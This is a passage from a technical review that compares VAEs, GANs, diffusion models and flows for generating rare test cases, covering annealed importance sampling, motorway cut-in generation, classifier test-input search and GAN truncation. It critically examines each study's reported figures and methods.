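### Annealed importance sampling

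Even with the noise, the density of an image x is an average over all latent vectors, as in any VAE. Averaging p_θ(x | z) over latent vectors drawn from the prior p(z) gives the right answer in principle, but almost no draw decodes to anything like x, so the estimate is nearly always far too low. Goodfellow and colleagues' method of placing a Gaussian on each generated sample is the same calculation and has the same problem.

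Annealed importance sampling approaches the right latent vectors gradually, through a series of distributions proportional to

p(z) · p_θ(x | z)^β,

where β rises from 0 to 1. At 0 this is the prior, and at 1 it is the true posterior. Each run works as follows:

1. Draw z from the prior and set its weight to 1.
2. Raise β by a small amount Δ and multiply the weight by p_θ(x | z)^Δ.
3. Move z with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so that it keeps up with the changing distribution.
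4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average of the final weights over many runs is an unbiased estimate of p_θ(x). Raising β in small steps keeps the weight from changing too much at once. If log p_θ(x | z) is −10,000 at the start and β rises in 10,000 equal steps, the first step multiplies the weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, whereas a single jump would multiply it by e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling also moves a population through intermediate distributions, but it estimates a failure probability instead of a density.

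Wu and colleagues used 16 runs per image and 10,000 intermediate distributions. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so the method gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Running it backwards, from β = 1 to 0, gives an upper bound, but the backward run must start with an exact draw from the posterior. Experimenters have such a draw only for images that the model generated, because they know which z produced them. On these images, the two bounds differed by less than 1.6 nats for five of the models and by about 10 for the larger GAN. The differences between models were much larger. The last column of the table gives the older estimate, which places a Gaussian around each of a million samples.

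| Wu and colleagues: average log-likelihood in nats | Test images | Training images | Test images, older estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 latent numbers | 991 | 1,299 | 351 |
| GAN, 50 | 627 | 648 | 300 |
| Moment matching, 50 | 593 | 607 | 277 |
| VAE, 10 | 705 | 791 | 409 |
| GAN, 10 | 329 | 347 | 260 |
| Moment matching, 10 | 347 | 359 | 263 |

With either decoder, the VAE scored over 350 nats higher than the other two models. The fixed noise doesn't explain this gap, since choosing a better variance raised the other models' scores by only 39 to 91 nats. The older estimate missed most of the gap and ranked the smaller VAE above the larger one.

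A VAE's own estimate of its likelihood can also be far off. Importance sampling with the encoder as the proposal underestimated the test log-likelihood by 165 nats for the larger VAE and 219 nats for the smaller one, even with 200,000 draws per image. A tester who ranked failures by such estimates could easily put them in the wrong order.

We can learn little about rare events from the likelihood gap. Among 100 samples from the larger GAN, 37 were ones and only one was a two, although each digit makes up about a tenth of the data. Wu and colleagues point out that making a class ten times too rare can lower an example's log-likelihood by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the wrong proportions can't explain a gap of 364 nats. If a model generates twos 1% of the time instead of 10% and gets everything else right, its expected log-likelihood falls by only 0.14 nats.

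Most of the gap must come from finer detail. Wu and colleagues looked for missing modes by using annealed importance sampling to find latent vectors that could have produced real digits, then decoding those vectors. The VAEs reproduced almost every digit, but the GANs and moment matching networks failed on some, including digits from their training data. The GANs' training and test scores were close, so they had not simply memorised the training images.

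A tester could use the same check on incident records by searching for latent vectors that reproduce a recorded near miss. This is quicker than waiting for the near miss to turn up among random samples. If a thorough search fails, the generator probably can't produce the event. Even if the search succeeds, the tester still doesn't know how often the generator would produce it.

These are small networks from 2016, and none of the ten digits is rare in the data. The study's method works for any decoder that supplies gradients, but the rest of the study is now mostly of historical interest.

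### Lane changes and cut-ins

Krajewski, Moers and colleagues (2018) applied both families to driving in *Data-Driven Maneuver Modeling using Generative Adversarial Networks and Variational Autoencoders*. According to the review *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023), they designed a GAN, TraGAN, and a VAE, TraVAE, to generate the paths of cars changing lanes. *A New Multi-vehicle Trajectory Generator to Simulate Vehicle-to-Vehicle Encounters* (2018) compared its own generator with a β-VAE, which changes the weight of the KL term, and with InfoGAN, a GAN whose latent variables are meant to control recognisable features. It reports that its own model was better at deliberately generating sensible encounters. Its new metric measures how independent the latent variables are, which does not show how well a model covers rare encounters.

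Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle (2025), in *Evaluation of Different Generative Models to Support the Validation*, compared a VAE with three kinds of GAN on over 8,000 recorded motorway cut-ins, described in the same way as in Kayatas and colleagues' earlier study. The GANs were a basic one, a Wasserstein GAN and TimeGAN, which uses adversarial training in a learned latent space designed to preserve the order of events. To imitate a shortage of data, the researchers trained every model on a random quarter of the cut-ins, about 2,000. Each model then generated as many cut-ins as the full set contains.

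The comparison uses two scores, and lower is better for both. MiVo is the sum of the average distance from a generated cut-in to the nearest recorded one and the variance of the distance from a recorded cut-in to the nearest generated one. The Hungarian distance is computed by pairing each generated cut-in with a different recorded one so that the total distance is as small as possible.

| Mammen and colleagues | Training time | Inference time | MiVo | Hungarian distance |
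|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 10 minutes | 11.5 ms | 0.155 | 0.246 |
| Basic GAN | 2 h 48 min | 4.6 ms | 0.253 | 0.326 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 2 h 55 min | 4.5 ms | 0.254 | 0.298 |
| TimeGAN | 19 h 45 min | 129 ms | 0.265 | 0.344 |

The VAE had the best result on both scores, trained fastest and matched the distribution of speeds most closely. The Wasserstein GAN missed some of the peaks in that distribution, and the other two GANs did worse. Mammen and colleagues note that such errors can lead to errors in an estimated failure rate.

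It is hard to say how much of the VAE's lead comes from better coverage, because the GANs' paths jitter from one time step to the next, which adds to every distance. The paths need smoothing before a simulator can use them. If the scores are plain distances over 100 time steps, as the paper defines them, independent jitter of 0.02 per step would raise a distance of 0.155 to 0.253, which is the whole gap between the VAE and the basic GAN. In two-dimensional maps of the cut-ins, the Wasserstein GAN covered the recorded data about as well as the VAE did, although its paths were the noisiest. Smoothing the paths before scoring them would have separated the effect of coverage from that of jitter.

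The VAE also had a better sampling method, because Mammen and colleagues again fitted distributions to its encoder's outputs, while the GANs started with plain Gaussian noise.

The full set of cut-ins also includes the quarter used for training, which favours models that copy their training data. A model that only replayed its 2,000 training cut-ins would get zero for the first part of MiVo, a score that no model generating anything new could match. Comparing the models with only the other 6,000 cut-ins would remove this advantage. Wu and colleagues found that VAEs fitted their training images much more closely than images they had not been trained on, while GANs did not, so the overlap may have favoured the VAE here.

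Neither score would reveal a missing rare event. If a model omits eight unusual cut-ins out of 8,000, and each lies one unit further from the nearest generated cut-in than the rest do, MiVo rises by about 0.001, a hundredth of the gap between the VAE and the basic GAN. A training set of 2,000 cut-ins has only an 18% chance of containing an event that occurs once in 10,000. Mammen and colleagues didn't score extreme cut-ins separately or run a driving system on any generated cut-ins.

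The researchers left out normalizing flows because they considered them less effective at capturing several modes, and diffusion models because they need a lot of computing. They tested neither claim. They did include TimeGAN, which took almost 20 hours to train, so high computing needs alone didn't rule a model out.

### Test images for classifiers

Image classifiers are simpler to test than controllers, because each test is one image with one answer. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model on image classifiers, using the same search procedure for each. The search starts with a latent vector whose image the classifier labels correctly and makes 25 slightly altered copies. In each round, it decodes the copies, keeps the ten that bring the classifier closest to an error, and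 replaces the rest with recombined and mutated versions of those ten. It stops at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds.

Maryam and colleagues gave each model 100 starting vectors in each of five tasks and ran every search with both a small and a large initial mutation. A misclassified image is useful only if it is valid and still shows what the original image showed. For example, if a three has turned into an eight, the classifier is correct to call it an eight. Two people therefore judged each misclassified image, and 364 people took part in total. The table gives the number of useful tests from 100 starting vectors, first for small mutations and then for large ones.

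| Maryam and colleagues: useful tests, small / large mutations | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
| Photographs of teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| Photographs of pizza (ImageNet) | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

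Diffusion clearly did best on photographs, while the GAN did best on digits and house numbers when mutations were large. Maryam and colleagues report that diffusion produced up to 80% more useful tests on the harder tasks. That fits the pizza results with small mutations (65 against 36) but greatly understates diffusion's advantage on CIFAR-10. They also report that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10 with large mutations, but their counts of 37 and 5 make it about seven times.

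The result doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Maryam and colleagues trained the VAEs and GANs on each task's own dataset, but for the diffusion model they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model already trained on a huge collection of pictures. That earlier training could account for much of its success on photographs, and its training on colour pictures may explain its poor results on grey digits. The researchers also made Stable Diffusion follow its text prompt less closely during mutation than when producing the starting image, so its pictures could change even where the latent vector hardly did.

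The VAEs' low total came more from blurry starting images than from the search. Their starting vectors were encoded from real photographs, but the decoded images were so poor that the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bears. With large mutations, nine of those 14 led to a useful test, compared with 46 of 87 for diffusion and 23 of 85 for the GAN. Fourteen images are too few to show that the VAE is better once it has a usable image.

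Diffusion is also slow. On CIFAR-10 with large mutations, an average diffusion search took 14 rounds of 25 images at 1.9 seconds per image, or about 11 minutes if the images are generated one after another. The GAN needed 26 rounds but took only about one second. After accounting for searches that ended in useless images, the GAN would yield over 200 useful tests per hour of computing, and diffusion about two. However, people would have to check about 14 misclassified images from the GAN to find one useful test, compared with two or three from diffusion. Which model is more efficient therefore depends on whether people or software check validity. A driving simulator can detect a crash automatically, but a person often still has to decide whether the traffic before it was realistic.

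These experiments don't measure rare events. The classifiers had accuracies between 75% and 99.5%, so errors were already common. Each search stops at its first error, and the scores don't show whether 40 useful tests reveal 40 different weaknesses or the same one. Maryam and colleagues list diversity as a goal for future work.

### How much the sampling settings matter

A comparison of families can also depend on how the experimenter draws samples from each model. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied one such setting, truncation, in a single type of GAN. StyleGAN2 first turns its random input into an intermediate latent vector w. Truncation moves w towards the average vector w̄:

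w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ to 1 leaves the images unchanged, and smaller values make them more typical. For each setting, the search collected 25 images that changed a classifier's answer, and two people judged whether they were valid. Diversity is the average visual difference between pairs of valid images. The table shows results from a search that also mixes in features of a second class.

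| Merabishvili and colleagues | Valid of 25: ψ = 1 | Valid of 25: ψ = 0.6 | Diversity: ψ = 1 | Diversity: ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 | 20 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Clothing | 23 | 24 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 17 | 0.424 | 0.383 |

Truncation nearly doubled the number of valid digit images, a difference as large as many of those between families in Maryam and colleagues' experiment. The gain on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. Diversity fell on all three datasets.

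Truncation is a poor choice for finding rare events, because it moves samples away from the edges of the latent space. Suppose that a feature appears only when one Gaussian coordinate is more than three standard deviations above its mean. With ψ = 0.6, the original draw must be more than five standard deviations above the mean, which is about 4,700 times less likely. This loss barely changes the average visual difference.

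Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each starting vector, only as far as needed to get a usable image. On digits, this found 15 valid images from 161 starting vectors, compared with 11 from 504 without truncation, and diversity rose to 0.252. It barely helped on CIFAR-10. The approach may suit testers better than a fixed ψ because it does not alter unusual samples that are already valid, but the experiment covers only small images and one kind of GAN.

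### Comparisons with a controller

None of these studies compares a flow, a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on one controller with known failures. Delecki and colleagues' tests of Diffusion-based Failure Sampling come closest, but each model used its own search method. Adaptive stress testing, for instance, had low coverage because it searches for the most likely failure, so its result doesn't show how a GAN would perform in its place.

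The staged procedure in Diffusion-based Failure Sampling could support a fairer test. It needs only a model that takes a desired robustness score as input and can train further on new runs. Flows, VAEs and GANs can all take that input, so a researcher could test each one in the procedure with the same simulator, number of runs and reference failures. Any difference in coverage would then come from the model and its training.

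The table sets this work beside the comparisons above and Gong and colleagues' test of Conditional Flow-VAE on traffic.

| Study | Objectives compared | Data | Controller in the loop | Measure of rare events | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Variational bound, game, moment matching | Handwritten digits | No | None | VAE |
| Mammen and colleagues | Variational bound, three versions of the game | Motorway cut-ins | No | None | VAE |
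| Maryam and colleagues | Variational bound, game, diffusion | Images in five tasks | No, image classifiers | None | Diffusion on photographs; GAN on digits and house numbers with large mutations |
| Merabishvili and colleagues | Game only, with different truncation | Images from three datasets | No, image classifiers | None | Depends on the dataset |
| Gong and colleagues | Variational bound, with and without flow matching | Recorded and simulated traffic | No | Near-miss rate | Flow matching |
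| Delecki and colleagues | Diffusion, Gaussian mixture, adversary trained against the system | Simulated F-16 and lunar lander | Yes, designed by hand | Coverage of known failures | Diffusion |
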